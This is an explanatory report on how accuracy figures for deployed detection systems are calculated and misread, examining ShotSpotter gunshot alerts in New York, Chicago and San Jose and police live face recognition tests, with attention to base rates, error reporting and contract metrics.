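# Field Audits of Deployed Detection Systems and Vendor Accuracy Claims

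## What does an accuracy figure for a detection system measure?

A detection system sorts events, people or items into those it flags and those it does not. Police forces use such systems to detect gunshots and to find wanted people in crowds, welfare agencies use them to score claims for fraud, and online platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. The companies that sell these systems and the agencies that run them often publish an accuracy figure, but auditors who examine the same system in use often find a very different one.

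ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Its maker, SoundThinking, gives its accuracy as 97 per cent, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* could confirm only 13 per cent of one month's alerts as shootings. Both figures can be calculated correctly because they measure different things. The company bases its figure on the errors that police departments report to it, while the audit counted the alerts for which officers found some evidence of a shooting. An alert that produced neither evidence nor an error report therefore counts as a success only in the company's figure.

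### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose someone can establish, independently of the system, what actually happened: whether a gun went off, whether the passer-by was the wanted man. This is the ground truth, and in practice it is often the hardest part to get. Given the ground truth, every decision has one of four outcomes. The system flags a real case (a true positive), flags something that was not a case (a false positive), stays silent on a real case (a false negative, or miss), or stays silent when there was nothing to find (a true negative). The usual rates are fractions made from these four counts:

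- Sensitivity is true positives divided by all real cases. Computer scientists often say "recall", and in face recognition the term is true positive identification rate, or TPIR.
- The false positive rate is false positives divided by all non-cases. In face recognition this is the false positive identification rate, or FPIR.
- Precision is true positives divided by all flags.
- Overall accuracy is true positives plus true negatives, divided by everything the system examined.
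- The base rate is real cases divided by everything the system examined. It belongs to the setting and not to the system.

False alert rates can have different denominators. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines the false positive identification rate (FPIR) as the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly return a match. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British police, instead divides false alerts by everyone who walks past the camera. Hardly anyone who walks past is on a watchlist, so the two rates are nearly the same.

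Other substitutions can mislead. London's Metropolitan Police raised 2,077 face recognition alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true and ten, or about 0.5 per cent, were false, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The force instead divided the false alerts by the more than three million faces it had scanned and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Both rates describe the same ten errors, but the second is more than a thousand times smaller. The choice of denominator also caused a public dispute in 2019 over the force's earlier trials. According to the technology site Verdict, the police divided wrong matches by faces scanned and got an error rate of 0.1 per cent, while University of Essex researchers divided them by reported matches and got 81 per cent.

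A system can have a tiny false positive rate and zero precision. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is far too few to estimate precision, but it shows how little an officer can infer from the false positive rate per face about whether an alert is correct.

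The name given to a figure can also mislead. SoundThinking quotes a "false positive rate" of under 0.5 per cent, but calculates it as a share of reported gunfire incidents, which makes it one minus precision. Calculating a false positive rate in the usual sense would require a count of every firework and backfire that the microphones picked up, including those the system correctly dismissed.

Most detection systems produce a score and flag cases that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more real cases. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures this trade-off for one product. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised 93.8 per cent of the people it should have, and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces it would wrongly match about 1 in 830 people not on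 the list. At 63, it recognised 83.1 per cent and raised no false alerts in the whole test. False alerts also increase with the length of the watchlist, because each extra face is another chance of a wrong match. The laboratory expects a list a tenth as long to produce about a tenth of the false alerts. A high sensitivity and a low false positive rate are therefore of little use together unless both come from the same threshold and, for face recognition, a stated list size.

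### The same detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector with 97 per cent sensitivity and a 3 per cent false positive rate examines 100,000 events in each of two settings. In the first setting, 1,000 of the events are real instances of what it is meant to detect, and in the second, half are.

| | 1,000 events real | 50,000 events real |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 970 | 48,500 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 1,500 |
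| False flags | 2,970 | 1,500 |
| Correctly left alone | 96,030 | 48,500 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Precision | 25% | 97% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When real events are rare, false alarms from 3 per cent of the many non-events outnumber correct flags from 97 per cent of the few real events, and three flags in four are wrong. A buyer who takes "97 per cent accurate" to mean that 97 flags in 100 are right is assuming the conditions in the second column, but may be about to install the system under those in the first.

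Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Correct flags then make up b × s of everything examined and false flags make up (1 − b) × f, which gives:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any given event is real multiplied by s/f, which is 97/3, or a little over 32, in both columns. A flag therefore raises odds of 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3, and even odds to about 32 to 1. To reach 90 per cent precision in the first column with sensitivity unchanged, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 3 per cent to about 0.11 per cent.

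Overall accuracy does not help with any of this. In the first column, a system that never flags anything would be 99 per cent accurate, which is higher than the detector's accuracy. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this problem for rare events in general.

Test sets split evenly between positive and negative cases are common. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues build tools to detect phishing sites, which are web pages that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. They name three published systems whose test sets were 50 per cent phishing. For *PhreshPhish* (2025), they trained several detectors and tested them on collections with different base rates, holding sensitivity at 90 per cent. The best detector's precision was 97 per cent when 24 per cent of pages were phishing, 54 per cent when 1 per cent were, and 9 per cent when 0.05 per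 cent were.

The formula accounts for most of that fall. The precision measured at a base rate of 24 per cent implies a false positive rate of about 0.74 per cent. With that rate, the formula predicts a precision of 55 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent, almost exactly what the team measured. At a base rate of 0.05 per cent it predicts 6 per cent, below the measured 9, but each collection at that base rate held so few phishing pages that results varied a lot between collections. Dalton and colleagues conclude that unrealistically high base rates largely explain most of the strong results in their field.

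Ignoring the base rate in this way is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists it as a common pitfall in the field, separate from choosing a bad metric, because a researcher can report a suitable metric and still misread it. The area under the ROC curve, the only part of the curve that many papers report, is easy to misread. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the area stays the same even when precision drops sharply as the base rate falls.

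In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) describe a hypothetical defence against faked video calls that stops 90 per cent of attacks and interrupts 1 per cent of honest calls. Its precision is 47.6 per cent if one call in a hundred is an attack, but 0.9 per cent if one in ten thousand is. The area under the curve is the same in both cases. They want anyone who advertises "99% accurate deepfake detection" to state the threshold, the base rate, and the kinds of fakes and channels tested. Buyers seem to need at least this much, since nobody can calculate the precision without the base rate.

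### Who counts the errors

The formulas above assume that someone knows the ground truth for every event. In daily use nobody does, and operators often fall back on counting the errors that other people bring to them: a police department complains about an alert, or a user appeals against the removal of a post. The published figure is then a product of two things:

reported error rate = true error rate × chance that someone reports an error

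Suppose a system raises 10,000 flags and 2,000 of them are wrong, a true error rate of 20 per cent. If people report one wrong flag in twenty, the operator receives 100 reports and can publish an error rate of 1 per cent, or "99 per cent accuracy", without falsifying anything. Readers cannot work out the true error rate from the published figure alone, because the same 1 per cent would result from a true rate of 1 per cent if people reported every error, 10 per cent if they reported one in ten, or 50 per cent if they reported one in fifty. Readers would also need a separate estimate of how often people report errors.

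The formula also slightly favors the operator because it assumes that every genuine complaint succeeds. Where the operator rules on complaints itself, the second factor becomes the chance that somebody complains and the operator agrees.

SoundThinking says in *ShotSpotter®’s Important Role in Improving Public Safety* that its 97 per cent accuracy figure is "derived directly from police department reports". Edgeworth Economics, the consultancy it hired to check the figure, acknowledges in *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) that reported accuracy may be higher than actual accuracy if a busy customer rarely reports errors. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), who are critics of the system, also point out that the company's figures leave out errors that the police do not report to it.

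Operators also learn about misses and false flags in different ways, so a single estimate of the chance that an error is reported will not fit both. Someone whose account a platform wrongly closes will notice, but a wanted man whom a camera fails to recognise will not report the miss.

Counting only confirmed cases as correct errs in the opposite direction, by understating precision. A gunman may pick up his casings and leave before anyone sees him, so officers responding to a correct alert find nothing. If investigators never confirm a false alert, the confirmed share of alerts equals precision multiplied by the chance that a real case leaves evidence they can find. A system with 60 per cent precision, in a city where officers find evidence of one real shooting in four, would show a confirmed share of 15 per cent. Some unknown share of the unconfirmed alerts are also real. Complaints therefore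 tend to give an upper bound on precision and confirmations a lower bound, and the gap between them can be very wide.

### Four ways of checking a system

How an examiner gets hold of the ground truth decides which of the rates the examiner can measure.

In a laboratory test, examiners run the system on stored recordings or images for which they already know the correct answers. ISO/IEC calls this offline testing of algorithms "technology evaluation". Such a test is easy to repeat, and it lets examiners compare rival products on the same material and measure sensitivity and the false positive rate at every threshold. But the examiners choose the conditions and the base rate, so any precision they report applies only to their test set. The College of Policing calls the large face recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology a good starting point, but says forces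 are still responsible for understanding how those results relate to the system they use.

A seeded trial puts known cases into a live deployment. Organisers add photographs of actors or police staff to the watchlist, and these people then walk past the cameras among the public. According to the College of Policing, this is the only way to measure sensitivity on the street, because otherwise nobody knows how many people on the list went by. The local radio station Vibe 107.6 reported in *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* that University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people for such a trial during an Essex Police deployment, and that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. Volunteers may behave differently from fugitives in ways that make the system look more accurate than it is. The trial also does not measure everyday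 precision, because the organisers decide how many listed people walk past.

A test can combine these two methods, as the National Physical Laboratory's did by using a laboratory procedure with real crowds and summer light. During five real police deployments in 2022, 401 recruits made almost 4,000 passes in front of the cameras, under instructions not to look down at their phones as they approached. The laboratory later ran the saved video through different software.

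An audit of operating records examines the alerts a system produced in ordinary use, the responses to them, and what staff recorded about how each one ended, as the New York auditors did. These records reflect the real threshold and base rate, and auditors can use them to estimate precision to the extent that the recorded outcomes are reliable. The records are much less useful for estimating sensitivity, because they omit cases the system missed unless those came to light another way, such as through an emergency call.

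The remaining method is to re-examine past decisions. A caseworker reopens a sample of old fraud findings, or a moderator reviews posts that a platform removed, and decides each one again with more time or fuller evidence. Reviewers can find errors without anyone complaining first, so the estimate does not depend on how likely people are to report them. If the sample includes items that the system did not flag, the reviewers can estimate its misses as well as its false flags. The result depends on the rules the reviewers apply, whether they can see the original verdict, and how much of the evidence still exists.

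## How often does a gunshot alert correspond to a shooting?

In New York in June 2023, between 13 and 95 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts corresponded to real gunfire, and police records are not enough to narrow the range. It is wide partly because of how the system works and partly because a gunshot often leaves little for an officer to find four minutes later.

### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud, sudden noises. The company's figure is about 20 sensors per square mile (cited in Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*). New York had more than 2,000 sensors, covering about 90 square miles.

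The system locates a noise by comparing when it reached different microphones. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres nearer to the first. The points that fit this difference form a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source is where the two cross. More microphones rule out false crossings and average out small timing errors. Buildings make this harder, because a sound that bounces off a wall travels further than the straight line the calculation assumes.

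Software then estimates the probability that the noise was gunfire. An employee at one of the company's review centres listens to the recording, checks the shape of the sound wave and which sensors picked it up, and either sends an alert or dismisses the noise. The company aims to finish all this within 60 seconds. In New York, where officers received the alerts on their phones, it took 43 seconds on average in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller.

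ShotSpotter's accuracy depends on both its software and its reviewers, and one person's quick judgement partly determines whether a noise becomes an alert. Reviewers dismiss most of the noises the sensors detect. If they dismiss a real shot as a firework, the police won't learn of it unless someone calls or a patrol comes across it.

### What the 97 per cent counts

SoundThinking's 97 per cent figure relies on police departments to report errors. The company hired the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to respond to its critics. In *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, Edgeworth says it confirmed both the 97 per cent figure and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent across all customers over two years.

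Edgeworth Analytics also tested whether under-reporting of errors inflated the accuracy figure. If it did, departments that report many possible errors should show lower accuracy, but accuracy did not appear to depend on how readily departments reported errors.

That is evidence against one kind of under-reporting, in which officers know an alert was wrong but do not tell the company. It has little bearing on errors that officers cannot recognise. Suppose 40 per cent of alerts are false, but officers can prove it for only one false alert in 50, perhaps because they find the spent fireworks. A department that reports every proven error would report 0.8 per cent of alerts as false, for an apparent accuracy of 99.2 per cent. One that reports half of them would have an apparent accuracy of 99.6 per cent. A consultant comparing the two could fairly conclude that reporting habits made almost no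 difference, even though the true accuracy in both departments was 60 per cent.

A controlled test would avoid this problem. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, criticizes SoundThinking for largely skipping the validation testing and error analysis expected of forensic methods, and concludes that the company's accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. That conclusion seems too strong for sensitivity, which researchers have tested with live trials, but fair for precision.

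### A contract score that false alerts improve

New York's police department had its own measure of performance. From March 2022 its contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90 per cent of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and place it within 25 metres, leaving aside guns with silencers and the smallest calibres. If the system fell short in a borough in two months of a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The New York City Comptroller gives the formula:

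performance rate = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published alerts are all the alerts the company sent to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the sensors did not detect, and false negatives are shootings that the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 published alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, so the score was 105/135, or 78 per cent.

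If the reviewers had also sent the police 105 alerts about fireworks that month, the score would have been 210/240, or 87.5 per cent. Another 60 false alerts would have raised it to 270/300, meeting the 90 per cent target, even though the system would have detected no more shootings.

The formula resembles sensitivity, but it counts every alert as a detected shooting, whether or not anyone fired a gun, and counts a miss only if the police know that a shooting happened. When a reviewer is unsure about a sound, sending the alert can raise the score but can't lower it. The auditors did not accuse the company of padding its alerts, but the contract gave it no reason to hold back doubtful ones.

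A fairer calculation would count only confirmed shootings, among the alerts as well as the misses. The auditors found that between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts led to confirmed shootings in the months they sampled. If the same was true in Manhattan in February 2022, between 8 and 21 of the 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, against 30 known misses. The system would then have caught 22 to 41 per cent of confirmed shootings. This estimate is rough because it applies citywide figures from later months to one borough, but it shows how much the 78 per cent figure depends on counting every alert as correct.

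Manhattan missed the target in eight months of 2022. The company blamed noise, building density and the nature of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors there. From January to June 2023 every borough scored above 90 per cent, yet only 8 to 13 per cent of alerts in those months were confirmed as shootings. The auditors had begun with July 2022 because its contract score was the lowest of the financial year, but it had the highest confirmed share in their sample, 20 per cent. One month is weak evidence, but a vendor that sent fewer doubtful alerts would produce this combination of a low score and a high confirmed share.

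Researchers can measure sensitivity more directly by firing guns at known times and places. Piza and colleagues describe the first such field trial, in Redwood City, California, where Watkins and colleagues (2002) found that the system detected nearly 80 per cent of test shots. Watkins's team fired blanks, which produce a different blast wave from live rounds, and expected the system to do better with real gunfire. In another trial in the same city, the system located blank shots to within 25 feet on average. These trials cannot measure how often a system mistakes fireworks for guns, because the testers set off only the sounds they want it to detect.

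### One month of alerts in New York

Officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be "unfounded" (firecrackers, for example), and could not settle the other 771. If u is the share of those 771 unconfirmed alerts that were real gunfire, then:

precision = (122 + 771u) / 940

If none of the unconfirmed alerts were real, precision was 13 per cent. If half were real, it was 54 per cent, and if all were, it was 95 per cent. The dispute between the company and its critics is almost entirely about what share of these alerts were real.

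New York police found that 5 per cent of the month's alerts were false, so precision could not have exceeded 95 per cent even if every unconfirmed alert had been gunfire. This does not refute the company's headline figure of 97 per cent, which covers many cities and includes errors other than false alerts. The company's false positive rate of 0.5 per cent is harder to defend as a guide to New York, because the police figure was ten times as high even without counting any unconfirmed alerts as false.

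One way to estimate u is to assume that the unsettled alerts resemble the 169 settled ones, 72 per cent of which were shootings. That works only if officers are equally likely to settle an alert whether gunfire or fireworks caused it. A pistol that ejects its casings leaves evidence that a revolver does not, and witnesses at a firework party may be willing to explain the noise, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

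The police department objected that the records show only what officers found at the scene, and that later evidence might confirm more alerts. This is reasonable, but the department does not track later confirmations and nobody else can, so there is no way to check how much difference they make. The department also said it was open to a better standard and that the auditors had not recommended one. The New York City Comptroller replied that the police should be able to measure accuracy in a way that includes later confirmations.

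The audit also has weaknesses. The auditors chose their first two months by judgement and say that their results cannot be projected to other periods. They describe 427 officer-hours spent on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts in June as potential waste, but 411 of those hours went on unconfirmed alerts, some of which must have been real shootings. They also count an alert as a confirmed shooting if someone called 911 to report one. Callers can mistake fireworks for gunfire, so 13 per cent is not a strict lower limit on the share of alerts that correspond to shootings.

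### Alerts compared with emergency calls

The audit's biggest gap is that it doesn't show how often officers confirm a shooting when a person reports one. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how poor a confirmed share of 13 per cent is for alerts. The auditors extracted 723 emergency calls about outdoor gunfire from the same month, but used them only to compare response times.

According to Piza and colleagues, Mares and Blackburn (2012) found that about 17 per cent of calls about shots fired in St. Louis led to ballistic evidence. Officers therefore found no bullets or casings after most human reports of gunfire either, which makes the New York figure less damning. But only about 2 per cent of the gunshot detection system's alerts in St. Louis led to such evidence. False alerts could explain the difference, but so could real gunfire that nobody else noticed. The data are also more than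 a decade old.

In May 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, examined Chicago dispatch records from July 2019 to April 2021. It found that 89 per cent of police deployments to ShotSpotter alerts ended with no gun-related crime on record, and counted more than 40,000 "dead-end" deployments. In August 2021 the city's Inspector General published a review of about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, and reported that officers found evidence of a gun-related offence after 9.1 per cent of them.

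Edgeworth Analytics, replying on SoundThinking's behalf, argued that the MacArthur researchers had misread the records. The researchers relied on the code that officers enter when they finish at the scene, and Edgeworth said nobody updates that code if evidence turns up later. For instance, a wounded person may leave for hospital before officers arrive, and other officers then file the report there. To show how much the codes miss, Edgeworth looked at emergency calls reporting that a person had been shot. Only 49 per cent of these calls had an outcome code for a gun event, both in districts without ShotSpotter (469 of 963) and in districts with it (1,430 of 2,897). Edgeworth argued that the MacArthur method would therefore count about half of all reports of a person shot as unfounded.

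This is a good argument against treating a missing code as proof of a false alert, but a weaker defence of the 97 per cent accuracy claim. If every one of those callers was right and the codes catch 49 per cent of real gun events, the 11 per cent of alerts with a gun outcome would imply a precision of about 22 per cent. Some callers were presumably wrong, in which case the codes catch more than 49 per cent and the implied precision is lower.

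The company could argue more strongly that most gunfire hits nobody and so leaves far less evidence than a wounding does. Outcome codes that cover half of reported woundings might cover a much smaller share of shots fired into the air. For precision to be near 97 per cent, officers would have to record a gun outcome for only about one real shooting in nine. That is not absurd, given that officers in St. Louis found ballistic evidence after only one shots-fired call in six. But Edgeworth Analytics did not report the share of ordinary shots-fired calls in Chicago with a gun outcome code, which would test this argument. The firm concedes in a footnote to its paper that the "person shot" figure is not comparable with the MacArthur one, because it leaves out the other reports of gunfire, which make up over 90 per cent of the relevant calls.

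The estimate that 88 per cent of gunfire goes unreported cannot be used to show that gunshot alerts are accurate. Supporters of the technology often say that so many alerts have nothing to corroborate them because most gunfire goes unreported, and the consultants cite the 88 per cent figure from the Brookings Institution. It appears to come from Carr and Doleac (2016), who found that only 12 per cent of the gunfire incidents detected in Washington and Oakland led to a 911 call. As Piza and colleagues point out, research of this kind assumes that every alert is a real gunshot. If many alerts are false, much of the "unreported gunfire" never happened.

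Data from two cities in Virginia allow a rough estimate despite this problem. Litch and Orrison (2011) found that 18 per cent of all alerts in Hampton had a matching 911 call, compared with 39 per cent of alerts where police found physical evidence of a shot. In Newport News the figures were 24 and 43 per cent. If people call about all real gunfire as often as they call about gunfire that leaves evidence, and never call about false alerts, then about 46 per cent of alerts in Hampton (18/39) and 56 per cent in Newport News (24/43) were real gunfire. Neither assumption is quite true. Residents sometimes report fireworks as gunfire, which would make these estimates too high, and they may be less likely to notice shots that leave no trace, which would make them too low. Piza and colleagues also note that vendors other than ShotSpotter ran the systems in these older studies of false alerts. The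 estimates are interesting mainly because they are so far from both sides' preferred figures.

### San Jose's narrower range

San Jose was able to determine whether most of its alerts were gunfire. In February 2023 the city began a pilot of a rival system made by Flock Safety, and its privacy office later published the results. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) describes San Jose as apparently the only city that requires its police to disclose accuracy data for gunshot detection. The system sent 123 alerts in the first four months. The city confirmed half as gunfire and found that 34 per cent were false, set off by things like fireworks, construction or backfiring cars. The results improved a lot after Flock recalibrated its sensors that July.

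| | Confirmed gunfire | Shown to be false | Unsettled | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13–95% |
| Flock, San Jose, first four months | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50–66% |
| Flock, San Jose, after recalibration | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81–93% |

The table shows that a city can avoid leaving large numbers of alerts unsettled. Only 12 per cent were unsettled in San Jose, so the city could say that at least four alerts in five were real, and could tell that recalibration had helped. New York could not detect an improvement of that size from its records, because a rise in precision from 50 to 80 per cent would fit within the same 13 to 95 per cent range. The table does not show that Flock's system is better than ShotSpotter. San Jose had about one alert a day in its early months and New York about 31, so San Jose's police may have had more time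 to investigate each one. The two cities may also have different standards of proof.

San Jose's figures also suggest that an accuracy figure may soon be out of date. The share of alerts known to be false fell there from 34 to 7 per cent after one adjustment to the same product. A city that buys a system based on another city's results assumes that the two have similar sensors, settings and background noise.

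### Faster police, but no fewer shootings

Even an accurate alert is useful only if the police can act on it. SoundThinking's customers mostly defend the system by saying that its alerts help police respond. The New York police argued that confirmed shootings were the wrong measure because alerts bring officers to the scene sooner, and to a more precise location, than 911 calls do.

The New York City Comptroller found that officers reached the scene 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Public data had suggested a difference of five minutes, but those data mixed calls about shootings with calls about robberies, burglaries and other emergencies. Including the 43 seconds the company needs to process a sound reduces the advantage to 55 seconds. But the 911 response time starts only when someone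 calls, and the police pointed out that frightened people may wait several minutes to do so, a delay that can't be measured from the records.

Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call. These 33 are the strongest evidence in the audit for keeping the system, since officers might otherwise have learned of them much later or never. There was one such shooting for every 28 alerts that officers responded to.

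Piza and colleagues looked for effects on crime in Kansas City and Chicago, which both installed ShotSpotter in 2012. They compared streets covered by sensors with uncovered streets, weighted so that the two groups had similar trends before installation. They also used satellite tracking of patrol cars to see how officers responded. In Kansas City, officers took 267 seconds to cover roughly the last 500 metres to a reported shooting when responding to an alert, and 391 seconds when responding to a shots-fired call. In Chicago the times were 139 and 149 seconds. Because these times cover only the end of the journey, they mostly reflect how well officers knew where to go and leave out any time saved before they set off.

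Police also collected more evidence. In Kansas City they entered about 30 per cent more ballistic evidence into the national database from the covered area than from the comparison streets. In Chicago they were 45 per cent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting. But police were no more likely to solve shootings in either city, and gun violence did not fall. The report's estimates for Chicago show slightly more shootings in the covered areas, with 15.6 more fatal ones on average. The sensors are unlikely to have caused the increase. The city may have installed them where violence was already getting worse in ways the comparison did not capture. The team's paper on Chicago, *Staggered Deployment of Gunshot Detection Technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024), reported no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings.

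Calls about shots fired fell by 22 per cent in Kansas City's covered area, but shootings, measured by the number of victims, did not. Residents may have stopped calling because they expected the microphones to detect the gunfire, not because there was less of it. If so, the system makes calls a slightly less reliable record for auditors to check its alerts against.

Other research is mixed. Mares found that gun assaults in Cincinnati fell by 46 per cent relative to a comparison area, the most favourable result among the studies Piza and colleagues reviewed. In Camden, New Jersey, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) studied 627 shootings and found that police drove 36 per cent of victims to hospital after an alert, compared with 4 per cent after a 911 call. Police and ambulances also arrived faster, but the death rate did not differ significantly. The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from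 an experiment in Philadelphia, where Ratcliffe and colleagues (2019) assigned sensors from another vendor to 17 of 34 camera sites. Police responses to gunshot incidents rose by 259 per cent around the sites with sensors, but confirmed gun crimes did not rise significantly.

Critics sometimes treat measures of benefit as measures of accuracy. Gizmodo's *The NYPD’s Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* reports a public defenders' analysis of more than 75,000 New York alerts over nine years, under 1 per cent of which led police to recover a gun or identify a suspect. This finding is a serious criticism of what the city gets for its money, but it doesn't measure precision, because an alert can be correct even if police find neither a gun nor a suspect.

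Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in 2024, which provided another test of the system. In May 2026 the University of Chicago Justice Project concluded that neither crime nor police response times had risen since (McDevitt, 2026, *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*). Homicides in the 12 neighbourhoods that lost their sensors fell by about 32 per cent in 2025, compared with 29 per cent across the city (WTTW News, 2026, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*). This is good evidence that removing ShotSpotter did not cause a surge in violence. It is weaker evidence that the system had no value, because homicides were falling steeply throughout the city and a few lives saved or lost would be hard to see in that trend.

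Supporters of the technology point instead to individual victims. Hecke (2026), in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection ‘pilot’*, reports that the local news site CWB Chicago counted 95 cases since the shutdown in which people with gunshot wounds seem to have waited a long time for help in areas that once had sensors. In some cases nobody called 911, and in others callers gave too little information for officers to find the victim. Of these victims, 61 per cent died, nearly three times the city's usual rate for people who are shot.

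The comparison of death rates is misleading. People who can walk or phone for help rarely lie undiscovered, so a list of victims whom police found late will include a higher share of badly wounded people, whether or not the delay harmed them. There is also no count of similar cases from the years when ShotSpotter was running, and the system missed shootings too. Still, the cases are consistent with the 33 New York shootings that nobody phoned in. And 95 cases over two years could easily have no noticeable effect on an average response time, so the University of Chicago findings and CWB Chicago's list could both be accurate.

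### Where cities stand in late 2026

The technology has continued to spread despite doubts about its accuracy. More than 90 cities had it when Chicago began its broad rollout, and more than 160 did by August 2024, according to the company's count reported in Undark's *In Some Cities, Second Thoughts About Gunshot Detection Sensors* (2024).

Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew the city's ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). The police had asked for nine more months while the city considered rival systems (Michigan Public, *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*, 2026). A brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) had urged the city to spend the money on community violence intervention instead, arguing that the system did not shorten response times or deter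 gun violence.

Chicago may bring back gunshot detection. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had called ShotSpotter "walkie talkies on a stick", came under pressure from the council to replace it, and nine firms, including SoundThinking, submitted bids. On 20 October 2026 his chief procurement officer announced a pilot in six police districts on the South and West sides. She wrote that the city would use the pilot to "independently evaluate vendors' claims" under real conditions, according to WTTW News. Hecke notes that all six districts used to have ShotSpotter, although the mayor had criticised the system for concentrating surveillance in Black and Brown neighbourhoods. Some aldermen called the announcement a delaying tactic.

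More than 72 per cent of voters then backed the return of gunshot detection in an advisory referendum on 3 November. By 18 November the pilot still had no start date and might not begin until early 2027, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). The pilot may also include technology from ZeroEyes that looks for visible guns in security camera footage. This could not be compared directly with microphones, which can pick up shots fired out of a camera's view but not guns that are carried without being fired.

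Chicago's tender required incidents to be reported to police within 60 seconds with 95 per cent accuracy, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. Whether a system meets that requirement depends on who measures accuracy and how. ShotSpotter would meet the accuracy figure if errors were counted from its customers' reports. Under the formula in New York's contract, it would have met the figure in some months if its reviewers had sent enough alerts. It would fall short if accuracy meant the share of alerts that officers confirm. A pilot could show whether a system meets the requirement only if the city decided beforehand how to classify alerts after which officers find nothing, and gave investigators time to check a sample of them against camera footage, hospital records and interviews with neighbours.

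*Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that on 18 November the council gave the procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. If she awards one by then, Chicago will have chosen a system before its pilot has tested any alerts.

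## Why do tests of one police face recognition system disagree?

Two research teams tested Corsight's live face recognition software, which Essex Police use. At the same threshold, one team found that it recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have, and the other found 51 per cent. Both teams recruited the people who walked past the cameras and knew their identities, so ground truth is less of a problem here than with gunshots. The gap probably comes from differences in the test conditions, but nobody has shown which differences mattered.

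### From a face to an alert

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software locates each face in the video and scores its similarity to every photograph on the list. Essex Police set the threshold for an alert at 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. If the best match reaches this threshold, the software alerts an operator in a police van, who compares the two pictures by eye. Officers may then stop the person to check who they are.

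The score is not a probability, so a 55 doesn't mean there is a 55 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. A 55 from a rival company's system may mean something different.

Police can miss a wanted person at several steps, and a test measures only the steps it includes. The camera may never get a clear view, the photograph on the list may be ten years old, or the operator may reject a correct match.

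### What the American results left out

The best-known tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs developers' algorithms on stored photographs and publishes the results. Companies often cite these results as a ranking. When Essex Police chose a supplier, Britain had no approved national test, so the force asked for independent results and Corsight supplied American results from 2022. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's review of how the technology affects different groups, reports them.

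NIST compared photographs in pairs and set a threshold at which the software wrongly matched white men once in 1,000 comparisons. At that threshold it wrongly matched Black women once in about 909 comparisons and white women once in 2,000. The difference between those two rates, 0.0006, was the smallest of any algorithm in the test, but the rate for Black women was still 2.2 times the rate for white women.

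The bigger problem is that NIST measured fairness at a threshold far too lenient for street use. It allowed about one wrong match in 1,000 comparisons, which may be acceptable when software compares a traveller with a single passport photograph. Essex Police compare each face with about 2,000 photographs, so at that rate about 86 per cent of passers-by would set off an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's results at a threshold of 55 work out at about one wrong match in 100 million comparisons, a rate roughly 100,000 times lower than in NIST's test.

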